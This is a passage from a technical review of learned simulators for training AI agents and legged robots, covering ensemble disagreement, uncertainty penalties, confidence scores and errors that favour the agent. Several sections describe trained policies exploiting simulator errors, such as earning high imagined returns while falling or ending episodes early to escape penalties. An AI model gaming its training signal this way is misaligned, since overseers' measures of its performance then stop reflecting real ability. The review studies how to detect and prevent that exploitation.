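where p̂ is the agent's success rate on a batch of tasks and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from its peak. The peak is at 50 percent because a task that always succeeds or always fails teaches the agent nothing about which attempts were better. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter agent on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. In a validation test, the trained simulator also led to a 12.3 percent better result than an untrained one that kept generating new tasks. Choosing tasks of the right difficulty clearly helps. But a task with a wrong reference answer earns the simulator full reward if half the agent's attempts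 match that answer.

Retraining the simulator alongside the agent can't correct an error about the environment without new real outcomes. Suppose two shops would have produced the same logs, but one accepts cancellations after dispatch and the other refuses them. A developer who trains from those logs, without contacting either shop, will follow the same process and end up with the same agent whichever shop the logs came from. The developer can't tell from generated data which shop the agent will face. Generated data can only help the agent make better use of what the logs and the language model's original training already contain.

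Generated data can also make a guess look like evidence. A buffer might hold one page accepting such a cancellation and one refusing it. If the simulator copies a stored page at random each time the question comes up and adds the copy to the buffer, the process is a Pólya urn. The share of acceptances eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, whatever the real shop does. DreamGym's simulator reasons about its examples instead of copying them, so the effect may be weaker. Removing the buffer lowered DreamGym's WebShop score from 63.9 to 59.2 percent, but that test removed the real and generated steps together, so it doesn't show the effect of the generated steps alone.

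### Success-only data, narrow data and forgotten corrections

Retraining on real data can create new errors if a developer selects the data badly, for example by keeping only successful sessions. Suppose the agent tries the cancel button on 100 half-shipped orders. The shop accepts 50 and refuses 50, and the agent then rescues 30 of the refused ones through the help chat. A simulator trained only on the 80 successful sessions will learn that the button works 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50. If a refusal locks the order, only 50 sessions succeed, and the button works in all of them. The simulator therefore overestimates how often the button works, and the error is largest when a refusal is permanent.

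WebEvolver appears to run this risk, because its formula for training the simulator uses the same filtered successes as its formula for training the agent. Fang and colleagues don't test for the resulting bias. CoMAP's formula has no such filter. LM2LM selects experiments by their predicted results but keeps the real results whether they are good or bad, so an experiment that was predicted to do well and then fails corrects the predictor. A developer can easily follow the same rule by training the agent on successes and the simulator on both successes and failures.

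Too many failures in the training data can also do harm. In the RWML experiments, 43 percent of the weaker agent's actions on ALFWorld were invalid. The method normally discards most of the transitions that are easy to predict. Without this step, the agent's success rate after prediction training was 2.9 percent instead of 32.6 percent. When scripted attempts with no invalid actions replaced the agent's own, skipping the step no longer caused a large drop.

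A complete record of one agent's behavior may still cover very little of the environment. As with the shortcut in Sutton's maze, an agent that has given up on a good plan won't produce the data that would correct the simulator. The helicopter experiments tested this by comparing methods with and without continued exploration data. The main experiments on language-model agents include no equivalent comparison. Lin and colleagues left one model family out of training, and their trained model still made the best proposals for it. That result tests whether the policy generalizes, not whether the predictor's data are broad enough.

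Old errors can return as well. Once the simulator learns that the cancel button fails, the agent stops pressing it, and later rounds contain no more examples of the failure. If the developer fine-tunes only on recent data, the simulator may forget the correction and again predict that the button works. Ross and Bagnell's method keeps all earlier data, and LM2LM keeps every experimental record in context, so the evidence isn't lost. However, a large model may still give too little weight to a few old examples.

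*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* tests whether training makes a model forget general skills. After training on ALFWorld, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by 2.4 points with RWML and by 10.1 points with word-for-word prediction training. LM2LM comes closer to testing whether old errors return, since Lin and colleagues tracked the predictor's accuracy through four rounds of corrections. But average accuracy can stay high even if an old exploit starts working again. A direct test would save every exploit exposed by real attempts and rerun it in the simulator after each update. None of these studies includes that test in its main results.

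## Whether ensemble disagreement tracks error in robots

Unlike retraining the simulator, an uncertainty penalty or a stopping rule can work from logged data alone, but only if the uncertainty estimate rises where the simulator is wrong. The best evidence that it does comes from legged robots.

### Walking policies from logged data

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) introduces a learned simulator called RWM-U and tests it mainly on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. The robot's state is 45 numbers, such as the speed of its body and the angle of each joint. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, summarizes the last 32 states and joint commands. Five small networks, or heads, each predict the next state from that summary. The average of their predictions becomes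 the next simulated state, and the spread between the predictions is the uncertainty u.

The policy is trained with MOPO-PPO, which keeps MOPO's penalized reward, r − λu, but uses PPO, the most common learning method in robotics. At each update, 4,096 imagined robots run for 100 steps, or two seconds of motion. The simulator takes its own previous predictions as input, and the penalty applies at every step.

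The results depended heavily on λ. The robot learned to walk when λ was 1. At 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the simulator but did badly outside it. At 2 or above, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements.

In simulated tests with a robot arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D, MOPO-PPO outperformed MOPO, CQL and versions without a penalty. The penalty mattered most for walking. Without it, the arm still did reasonably well when the logged data was broad enough, but the walking robots fell or collided.

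Li and colleagues also ran policies trained from logs on a real ANYmal D and a real humanoid. According to ETH Zurich's project page, these policies performed about as well on hardware as strong policies trained by ordinary trial and error and, once some real data were added, better than policies trained in a physics simulator. One experiment used about an hour of logs (180,000 steps) from the real ANYmal D. Li and colleagues report that these logs alone were not enough for fully stable training, partly because they didn't show when the robot's feet and knees touched something. Adding simulated logs with that information helped.

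### A smaller gap between imagined and tested reward

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* reports that, in a reproduction of MOPO-PPO in simulation, stronger penalties lowered imagined reward and narrowed its gap to tested reward. They also kept the policy in states where the ensemble's heads agreed.

A smaller gap between simulator and test scores doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. Suppose an unpenalized policy scores 0.9 in the simulator and 0.4 in the test, while a robot that stands still scores 0.1 in both. The robot that stands still has no gap but performs worse. The penalty is useful only if it raises the test score, as it did for Li and colleagues at λ = 1.

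The paper's main experiment used disagreement to train the simulator, not the policy. Each training rollout ended once the average disagreement across a batch passed a threshold, so rollouts were short at first and grew longer as the simulator improved. The simulator became as accurate as one trained on a fixed 32-step schedule, with 72 percent fewer rollout steps. But replaying the same sequence of rollout lengths without measuring uncertainty worked equally well. Disagreement was therefore useful for setting a good schedule automatically, but the experiment gives little evidence that it can identify individual bad predictions.

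### Ranking errors and sizing them

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) directly tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks error. The uncertainty tests, first reported in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), used the RWM-U model and the ten 20-second recordings that Li and colleagues had released. Singh ran the model along the recorded joint commands and compared its disagreement with its actual error.

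At 100 steps, the rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. Errors grow along almost any rollout, so the step number alone would also correlate with them. But from eight steps on, disagreement ranked errors better than the step number did, and a correlation of 0.42 remained after Singh controlled for both the step number and the rollout.

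The ensemble's disagreement greatly understated its error. If the disagreement were a calibrated standard deviation, about 68 percent of outcomes would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6 percent did at 100 steps. To cover 68 percent, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

A threshold works if disagreement ranks the errors correctly, but a penalty also needs disagreement to have the right scale. Suppose an action at step 1 has a predicted gain of 0.10 and a simulator error of 0.066, in units of reward, while an action at step 100 has a predicted gain of 0.30 and an error of 0.62. Only the first is worth taking, because its gain exceeds the possible error. If disagreement understates the errors by factors of 6.6 and 31, it is 0.01 for the first action and 0.02 for the second, and subtracting it from the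 gains favors the second action.

A threshold of 0.015 allows the first action and rejects the second. No single λ does both, because it would have to be below 10 to allow the first and above 15 to reject the second. Raising λ can't fix this, because the factor changes along the rollout.

This favors methods such as MOReL and MACURA, which compare disagreement with a threshold. They still need a sensible threshold, and disagreement must still rank errors correctly in the states a new policy visits. Singh's 0.90 comes from recorded commands, with no policy exploiting the simulator's errors. Similar measures ranked errors less well in Lu and colleagues' tests on policies that did exploit the simulator.

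Part of the scale problem arises because RWM-U gives all five heads the same averaged state at every step. Their disagreement at step 100 therefore reflects only uncertainty about the next step, not the error the rollout may already have accumulated. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent.

Singh also tried a separate multiplier for each rollout length, fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth. This brought coverage within 10 percentage points of the 68 percent target at all six lengths. Very large errors were still too common. At 100 steps, only 84 percent of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, rather than the expected 95 percent.

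Using each head's own estimate of its spread, as MOPO does, would have been worse. The released code trains that estimate by drawing a random prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ and penalizing its squared distance from the true value y. The average penalty is

E[(μ + σε − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is always smallest at σ = 0, so training pushes σ toward zero however noisy the data are. In the released model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the error at one step. The policy never uses this number, so the flaw doesn't affect RWM-U's penalty, but it would ruin a penalty that relied on σ.

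Singh used no physical robot, and all of these measurements come from simulated recordings of one robot trotting on flat ground. The released model may have been trained on those recordings.

### Better predictions without better walking

Singh then trained policies in different versions of the simulator and tested them in a separate, hand-built physics program. On a walking score from 0 to 1, standing still scores 0.07 and Li and colleagues' released policy scores 0.94. Two policies that Singh trained in the released simulator with little compute scored 0.61 and 0.57.

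Next, Singh fine-tuned 18 versions of the released simulator on data from the physics program. All 18 predicted the robot's motion one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Twenty fine-tuning steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure. Only two of the 18 were more accurate at 100 steps, so part of the problem may be that short-range accuracy is the wrong measure. Singh couldn't determine whether accuracy at 100 steps predicts walking, because there were so few simulators and they all came from one model.

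Another set of simulators failed in a way that closely fits simulator exploitation. Singh trained these from scratch on the released recordings, without an uncertainty penalty. Policies trained in three of them earned imagined returns of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 in the released simulator, yet fell in every test. At most 0.2 percent of the imagined episodes ended in a fall. The recordings contain no falls, so the simulators had no examples to learn from. A penalty didn't fix this by itself. In a five-headed version trained on the same recordings, one policy stood still and another fell every time.

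Singh also trained new simulators on up to 6 million steps from the physics program, including falls and random movement. While Li and colleagues' policy walked inside them, the heads disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04 on average, compared with 0.46 in the released simulator. With the same λ, a policy trained in the 6-million-step simulator learned to end its imagined episodes after one step, because this also ended the penalties. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in training the simulators, but the failure also shows that a λ tuned for one simulator can be far too large for another.

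The most useful check was to run Li and colleagues' policy in each simulator, the released one and its 18 fine-tuned versions, before training a new policy there. The policy's success at following speed commands and the disagreement among the simulator's heads while it walked each had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the new policy's walking score. Disagreement may therefore help to choose between simulators even when its scale is wrong. But the check needs a policy that already works, and it may only measure how far fine-tuning had moved each simulator from the original.

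### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

In RWM-U, disagreement at least rises with the error. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this relationship can fail when a robot works from camera images. They studied Dreamer, a widely used method whose simulator compresses each image into a short internal code, called a latent state, and predicts the next code instead of the next image.

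On four simulated control tasks, researchers trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. They then ran 50-step rollouts from the most and least familiar starting states. To measure the true error, they converted the latent states into body positions and replayed the same actions in the physics program.

From unfamiliar starting states, ensemble disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the error kept growing. Disagreement stayed low throughout when the starting states were familiar, even though the error grew there too. The simulator also systematically overestimated rewards, but its reward predictions were accurate when it received new images along the way.

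Berger and colleagues argue that rollouts drift toward states that are common in the training data, whether or not the real robot would reach them. Suppose a simulated robot trips, and the simulator then shows it running normally. All five networks can predict the next step of normal running, so they agree. Their disagreement measures whether that step is familiar, not whether the robot could have recovered from the trip. In tasks that reward running at every step, familiar states also tend to have high rewards.

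For comparison, the researchers ran an ensemble that predicts numerical states directly. From an unfamiliar start, its rollout became unstable and its members' disagreement stayed high, which makes the error easy to detect. The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence on uncertainty because it comes from two-dimensional plots that the researchers call qualitative.

The drift makes a hard stop more attractive than a graded penalty, because the stop ends the rollout at the trip, before the policy can collect rewards for running that never happened. Neither method helps when a rollout starts from a familiar state and goes wrong gradually, because the ensemble's disagreement never rises.

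### Trust that cannot recover

LucidWM, a method introduced by Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, makes an early doubt count for the rest of the rollout. It applies to simulators whose latent states consist of categories. For each state and action, the simulator produces an amount of evidence S for its prediction, and the doubt is

u = W/(W + S)

where W is a constant, usually 2. If the simulator had simply counted eight earlier examples, the doubt would be 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2. With no examples it would be 1, even if the state and the action were each familiar separately. A standard Dreamer model in effect assigns every prediction a doubt of 0.01, as if it had seen 198 examples.

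A neural network doesn't keep such counts. Many values of S also fit the data equally well, so ordinary training doesn't determine S. Wen and colleagues therefore add a training term that pulls S toward zero. Recorded transitions counteract this pull, so S should stay high only where the simulator has relevant training data.

Each step's trust is τ = (1 − u)/0.99, and the trust in a rollout is the product over its steps. If one step has a doubt of 0.5, trust falls to about 0.51 and can't rise again, however familiar the later states look. In training, the return from step t is

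Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − κτ)V(sₜ₊₁) + κτRₜ₊₁]

where V is the critic's estimate, τ is the trust in the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and κ is normally 0.95. When trust is low, the critic's estimate replaces most of the imagined future. This helps only if the critic is more reliable than the simulator at that point, and Sims and colleagues showed how badly a critic can fail at the end of a rollout.

Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM on four existing simulator designs and compared it with 17 other uncertainty measures. In one test, they opened a sealed room in a maze after training. They scored each measure by how often it was higher for a view of the new room than for a familiar view, so guessing would score 0.5. LucidWM scored between 0.77 and 0.96. Disagreement among three separately trained Dreamer models scored 0.21, which means it was usually lower for the new room than for familiar views. The new room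 had the same walls as the rest of the maze and differed only in layout.

Another test replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. LucidWM's uncertainty estimate rose in all 16 combinations of simulator and task, by anywhere from 15 percent to more than fivefold. A further test discarded the fifth of imagined steps with the highest uncertainty, comparing only steps at the same depth so that the method could not gain just by discarding later steps, which are less accurate. Across ten runs, this cut the average error of the remaining steps by 11 percent, compared with 3.6 percent when choosing steps by the entropy of the predictions, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

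The effects on behavior are less certain. In a single maze run, an agent that turned back when its uncertainty estimate stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps instead of 362. In the survival game Crafter, choosing between imagined futures by their estimated reliability reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps over 50 runs.

None of the experiments used a physical robot or repeated Berger and colleagues' test. Multiplying trust should help after a robot trips, because the first step of the rollout is unfamiliar. It would help less with rollouts that start in familiar states and drift gradually, unless LucidWM's uncertainty estimate rises where ensemble disagreement did not. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't solve the problem, because the problem comes from how the simulator represents states.

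### Conditions behind the successes

The results in which disagreement tracked error share several conditions, though no experiment varied them one at a time. The condition with the strongest support is a compact numerical state. When the state consists of 45 measured quantities, the distance between two predictions has a physical meaning, and a rollout that goes wrong tends to reach unusual values. Both advantages are much weaker in image-based simulators.

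Smooth dynamics probably help as well. At 50 steps per second, a walking robot changes little from one step to the next, so a small error usually has little immediate effect. Contact with the ground is the main exception, and the missing contact data made training on the real recordings less stable.

Training the models separately helps, but RWM-U succeeded even though its heads share 89 percent of their parameters and so tend to make the same mistakes. Singh found that five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident. Separate training did not help the Dreamer models recognize the new room.

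Finally, the walking robots had a fixed task, following speed commands under one reward formula, so Li and colleagues could find a suitable λ by trying a few values and testing the resulting policies. An agent in the simulated shop would have to cancel orders, change addresses and request refunds, and a penalty that suits one of these tasks might be too weak or too strong for another.

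## Estimating the uncertainty of language-model simulators

In a robot simulator, ensemble disagreement is a distance between predicted positions and speeds. When a simulator generates a web page, a tool response or terminal output, a developer first has to decide which differences between texts count as disagreement.

### Five responses from a refund tool

Suppose an agent asks a tool to refund $30 for a damaged item. The developer runs the simulator five times on the same call.

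| Sample | Simulated response | Refund issued? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of $30.00 issued | Yes |
| 2 | Success: $30 returned to card | Yes |
| 3 | Your refund is complete ($30) | Yes |
| 4 | status: ok, amount: 30.00 | Yes |
| 5 | Refund declined: return window closed | No |

A common measure of spread is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. If only identical texts share a group, all five responses are in different groups and H is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, the highest possible value for five samples. If the groups are "refund" and "no refund", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and H is 0.50. If the fifth sample had also reported a refund, H would be 0 by outcome but still 1.61 by text.

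Comparing the wording doesn't help much, because "Refund approved" and "Refund declined" differ by only one word. Li and colleagues note in their survey of text simulators that a simulated step rarely has a single correct result. Some simulators predict only what an action changes, which leaves less text to compare. The groups also have to suit the task. If the agent has to tell the customer when the money will arrive, two responses with different dates belong in different groups.

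Even when the samples are scored by outcome, an H of 0.50 can have several causes. The real tool may refuse one request in five at random, and then the simulator is right and the uncertainty is aleatoric. Or the tool may check the purchase date, which the agent's session doesn't show. Even the best possible simulator would then give mixed answers, and more logs wouldn't change that, but looking up the order would. Or the logs may contain no refunds for damaged items, and the simulator is guessing. A policy can exploit the simulator only when the simulator guesses wrongly, but all three cases can produce the same five samples.

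Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, make a similar objection to measuring uncertainty from simulated futures, and add that rare outcomes take many samples to find. If the simulator gives a refusal a 10 percent chance, five samples miss it 59 percent of the time, and a developer needs 299 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1 percent outcome. They propose letting the agent query directly what is known and unknown about the current state. This improved performance in text games where they had written the tracking rules by hand. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains a language model to track hidden facts in words that express degrees of probability, and its estimates became more accurate as evidence accumulated. An agent with such a record could look up the purchase date before requesting the refund, whereas an uncertainty penalty would only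 discourage the request.

### Estimates from a single simulator

The estimates that need the least compute use the probabilities the simulator assigns to each token as it writes. The probability of the whole response is misleading, because a simulator that assigns all its probability to a refund but has 20 equally likely ways to word it gives each wording only 5 percent. Averaging the entropy over all tokens can hide uncertainty about the outcome. If a 40-token response has one uncertain word, "approved" or "declined", with an entropy of 0.50 nats, the average is only about 0.01. A better design has the simulator choose the outcome from a fixed list before it writes anything else.

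A language model's probabilities can be accurate on familiar cases but almost useless on unfamiliar ones. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to read a description of a robot arm pushing a cube and give probabilities for a fixed list of 12 outcomes, nine of them hazards. They calculated the true probabilities by running each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. On new layouts of a familiar kind, the model's hazard probability was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. On unfamiliar layouts, which varied the distance to the table's edge, it was off by 29.0 points, barely better than the 31.3 points from giving the same number every time.

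The training method can also damage a simulator's probability estimates. Shi and colleagues trained the accurate model further on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. Training with the usual objective for such comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the 80 combinations. Training on the actual outcomes left at most 1.4 points on those outcomes.

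Training a simulator to prefer whichever prediction is closer to the real outcome can make its probabilities unusable. Suppose a shop refunds $100 half the time and $0 the other half, but never $50. A prediction of $50 is closer than $100 when the shop refunds $0, and closer than $0 when it refunds $100. The $50 prediction therefore wins half its comparisons against each real outcome, and the training objective gives all three outcomes a probability of one third.

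*Semantic entropy* works on free text. The developer samples several responses, groups those with the same meaning and computes H over the groups, as in the refund example. Another language model usually compares pairs of responses to check whether they mean the same thing. Five samples require five times as much simulation as one, plus up to ten comparisons. The model can mistakenly treat a refund to a card and a refund in store credit as the same outcome. For tool responses, ordinary code can often extract the relevant fields instead. Taking several samples at least prevents the agent from relying on one lucky prediction. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) advises agents to plan for a range of possible actions by other people, because plans built on a single prediction look better in the simulator than in reality.

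The simulator can also output its confidence as a number, which takes a few extra tokens. This number is just another prediction unless training ties it to real outcomes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to output, with each action, the probability that they will complete the task. One of its training rewards uses the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). This reward is highest on average when the agent outputs the real probability of success. A simulator trained this way would output 80 percent for the randomly refused refund, and might output the same for a refund it had no information about.

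None of these measures isolates epistemic uncertainty. Each can also be low when the simulator is wrong, because a simulator that has learned a false rule will give high probability to predictions that follow the rule, repeat them in every sample and state them with confidence. Wen and colleagues attribute this to taking the estimate from the prediction itself. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most existing methods score a single answer, while an agent needs an estimate that covers its whole sequence of steps and predicts whether it will succeed.

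### Comparing several simulators

With several simulators, a developer can split the uncertainty into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average H of each simulator + disagreement

Suppose five simulators each give the refund an 80 percent chance of going through. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.50 nats. The average entropy of the individual predictions is also 0.50, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is 0. If four simulators instead give the refund a 100 percent chance and the fifth gives it 0, the entropy of the average prediction is still 0.50, but all of it is disagreement. Disagreement is the only one of these estimates that measures epistemic uncertainty separately from randomness. It misses the epistemic uncertainty that all five simulators share, which is included with the randomness in the average entropy of the individual predictions.

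Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much error ensemble disagreement misses. They combined the predictions of two or more language models and compared the result with the average single model. The improvement is the part of the error that disagreement reveals, and disagreement misses the rest of the avoidable error. Both parts shrank as models grew, but the missed part shrank faster. In their fits for the Qwen family, making the models ten times larger cuts the revealed part by 24 percent and the missed part by 47 percent. For the larger public models, disagreement also predicted error better than entropy did. These results make ensembles more promising for large simulators, although the tests measured next-token prediction on ordinary text.

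The models in such an ensemble have to train separately, which takes a lot of compute. According to a curve fitted by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, models that share the first half of their training lose 63 percent of the disagreement that separate training would give, and those that share the first 90 percent lose 82 percent. LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, produced only a quarter to a half as much disagreement as full training from the same checkpoint. Five simulators fine-tuned from one language model share nearly all their training, so they may agree on most of that model's mistakes. Rewarding the models in an ensemble for disagreeing increased their disagreement, but mostly by making each model worse.

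A cheaper option is to prompt existing models from different developers, but these also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models shared wrong answers more often if they came from the same developer, had the same architecture or were more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence on a small sample of science questions.

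Models can also disagree for reasons other than missing knowledge. Ali (2026) compared 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly due to one small model. A developer who asks several models to pick an outcome from a list should therefore vary its order.

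*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures shared errors by pairing repeated answers from two models and dividing the number of pairs in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. A developer could apply this measure to logged transitions before building an ensemble. At a value of 0.6, the models would disagree on only 40 percent of the pairs that contain an error. An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement would be zero for the other 60 percent, so a policy could exploit those errors.

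### Error detectors and distance from the logs

A developer can also train an *error detector*. The simulator predicts logged transitions that it didn't train on, the developer marks each prediction right or wrong, and a second model learns to predict the mark. This requires held-back logs and a way to check predictions, but adds only one short model call per step. The detector estimates the total chance of error, including errors due to randomness. Its main weakness is that it learns from logged actions, so it may be no more reliable than the simulator when the policy presses a button that nobody pressed in the logs. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' tests on text, ensemble disagreement predicted the larger models' errors better than a simple detector that used a model's internal activations.

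Distance from logged transitions measures missing data more directly. The developer searches the logs for the most similar earlier calls and treats a call without close matches as uncertain. *Firefly* (2026) uses this method in a tool simulator for training agents. If the agent's call exactly matches a logged one, the simulator returns the logged response. If the search finds only similar calls, a language model either writes a response based on them or rejects the call as different in meaning. If the search finds nothing similar, the simulator returns an error. The search takes little compute, and the simulator doesn't have to invent a response when it has no relevant example.

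However, a small distance from the records doesn't guarantee a small error, because similar calls can have different results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted how changes to a training recipe would affect small language models. One proposal was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. The most similar changes tested on other models had mostly helped, so a nearest-neighbor method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But this model's standard recipe already used Muon, and the change made the model worse by 0.036. A language model without any of those records predicted that it would get worse by 0.035. The refund tool has the same problem if two identical calls concern orders with different purchase dates.

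### Confidence scores in MLE-World

The most direct evidence on a language-model simulator's confidence comes from *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to simulate program runs. The training data were 497,056 machine-learning programs that agents had written and run for 17 Kaggle competitions. Of these programs, 52 percent had crashed and 7 percent had timed out or been interrupted. The simulator takes as input the program, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It predicts the type of error that stops the program, if any; the terminal output; the validation score, which the program computes on data held back from training; and whether the program writes a submission file.

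The simulator has a single token for each of 82 outcomes, made up of 81 error types and "no error", and writes this token first. Its confidence score is the probability of the most likely outcome:

p_max = max over c of p(c | program)

The score needs no extra samples. The table shows how often predictions matched real runs on 1,700 new programs for competitions used in training and on 300 programs for three competitions left out of training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a larger general-purpose model not trained on these logs.

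| Predicted field | MLE-World, same competitions | DeepSeek, same competitions | MLE-World, new competitions | DeepSeek, new competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal output | 77.9% | 41.1% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| Error type | 86.4% | 57.2% | 60.3% | 63.7% |
| Validation score within 5% | 78.1% | 18.6% | 44.7% | 21.3% |

Another language model counted terminal outputs as matching if it judged that they would lead an agent to the same repair. Its judgments agreed with human labels on 96.7 percent of 120 test cases. Syntax errors are visible in the code, and MLE-World predicted all of them, but it got the terminal output right for only 46 percent of programs that timed out or were interrupted.

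Ko and colleagues divided the 1,700 programs into five groups by confidence. The predicted error types, terminal outputs and validation scores all matched real runs more often as confidence rose. The first token's probability therefore also indicates how reliable the later fields are. Running the same program twice usually gives a similar result, so most of the uncertainty is probably epistemic, as it was for the simulated robots.

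For programs that the simulator expected to succeed, though, confidence only weakly indicated how accurate the predicted score was. Among those with a confidence of at least 0.90, the predicted score was more than 5 percent off in 15.5 percent of cases. Lowering the cutoff to 0.50, which included almost all of these programs, raised that share only to 17.8 percent. This isn't surprising, because p_max measures whether the program will crash, and a program can run without errors and still score badly.

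The more serious gap is that Ko and colleagues didn't test whether confidence fell with accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy on terminal output fell by 25 points on the new competitions, and an uncertainty penalty would need confidence to fall too. The 1,700 programs also came from agents that had not been trained to score well in the simulator.

Searches found no comparable test of a web or tool simulator's confidence. *EnvSimBench* (2026) could be used for one. It has 400 test cases from 167 simulated tool environments, and gets the correct answers by running code instead of asking a language model. A developer could record a simulator's confidence on each case and check whether it makes fewer errors when its confidence is higher.

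### Lowering the reward, stopping or running the action

A developer can subtract an uncertainty estimate u from the imagined reward, as MOPO does. Besides having the right scale, u should then exclude randomness in the real environment. Suppose the real refund tool refuses one request in five at random, and the simulator predicts this correctly. The request is worth 0.8 on average. Subtracting the prediction's entropy of 0.50 with λ = 1 lowers this to 0.3, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed voucher worth only 0.4. Using disagreement between simulators as u would avoid this mistake, but would miss any error they share.

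The uncertainty estimate can also be used to end the rollout, as in MOReL. Its ranking of steps then matters more than its scale. The simulator in *Firefly* does something similar but less drastic: it returns an error message and lets the agent continue. The risk is that the agent learns that a valid call fails when the call is only missing from the logs.

Searches found no study that trains a language-model agent with a MOPO- or MOReL-style penalty on its simulator's uncertainty, though one may exist. Among the nearest results, *SELAUR* (Zhang et al., 2026) calculates uncertainty from the agent's own token probabilities, not a simulator's, and uses it to reshape the reward for failed attempts so that the agent can learn more from them. To test a penalty properly, researchers would have to train the same agent in the same simulator with the penalty, without it, and with a random penalty of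 the same average size, and compare success in the real software. Comparison with the random penalty would show whether any benefit came from identifying where the simulator was wrong.

The third use is to run the action for real when the simulator's confidence is low. MLE-World does this while an agent searches for a good program, without training the agent. At each step, the agent writes several candidate programs, and the simulator's predictions guide the choice of one. If the simulator's confidence is below a threshold, the chosen program runs for real. Otherwise the agent continues from the predicted output. A program with a new best predicted score runs whatever the confidence, so an overconfident prediction can't decide the final submission. Programs predicted to time out never run.

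This cut real running time by 30 to 40 percent across five search methods. Average final scores rose for four methods and fell slightly for the fifth, but only one of these changes was clearly larger than the margin of error. In a separate comparison, the confidence gate used 4.49 hours of real execution per trial and reached a similar score to a gate that ran half of the optional checks at random, which used 5.54 hours.

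That saving may not come entirely from identifying unreliable predictions. The confidence gate used separate thresholds for predicted successes and failures. The success threshold was so low that, on the held-out programs, it would have skipped 99.6 percent of their running time. Predicted successes took a median of 115 seconds to run and predicted failures 3 seconds, so skipping nearly all the successes saves time even if confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

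Uncertainty can even be a reason to choose an action when a real run follows. One of Ko and colleagues' methods adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted score, in case the simulator has underestimated a good program. In a test where chosen programs normally ran for real, the average result was at the 45.4th percentile of the competition leaderboards with the bonus and the 38.6th without it, though results varied considerably between runs. If an agent trained only on simulated scores, the same bonus would encourage it to exploit the simulator's errors.

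An agent could also decide for itself when to simulate and when to act. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested this arrangement and found that the agents used the simulator poorly.

Running uncertain actions for real is harder in an online shop than with programs, because the developer would first have to repeat the earlier simulated steps in a sandbox. This may fail if the simulator generated a page that doesn't exist there.

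## When simulated software is too lenient

An uncertainty estimate doesn't distinguish simulator errors that help the agent from those that hurt it, but the two affect training differently. If the simulated shop wrongly refuses a cancellation, the agent learns to try something else, whereas if the shop wrongly accepts one, the agent learns to repeat the request. So even if the simulator's errors are evenly balanced at the start of training, most of those the agent encounters later may be in its favor.

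### Four errors that can favor the agent

A simulator can make four errors that favor the agent. It can accept actions that the real software would refuse (*lenient transitions*), report unfinished tasks as done (*hallucinated success*), show records that never existed (*invented state*), or lose earlier changes (*lost state*).

| Error | Online shop | Office tools | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient transition | An expired coupon takes 20 percent off | The calendar books a room that is already taken | A program runs without a package it needs |
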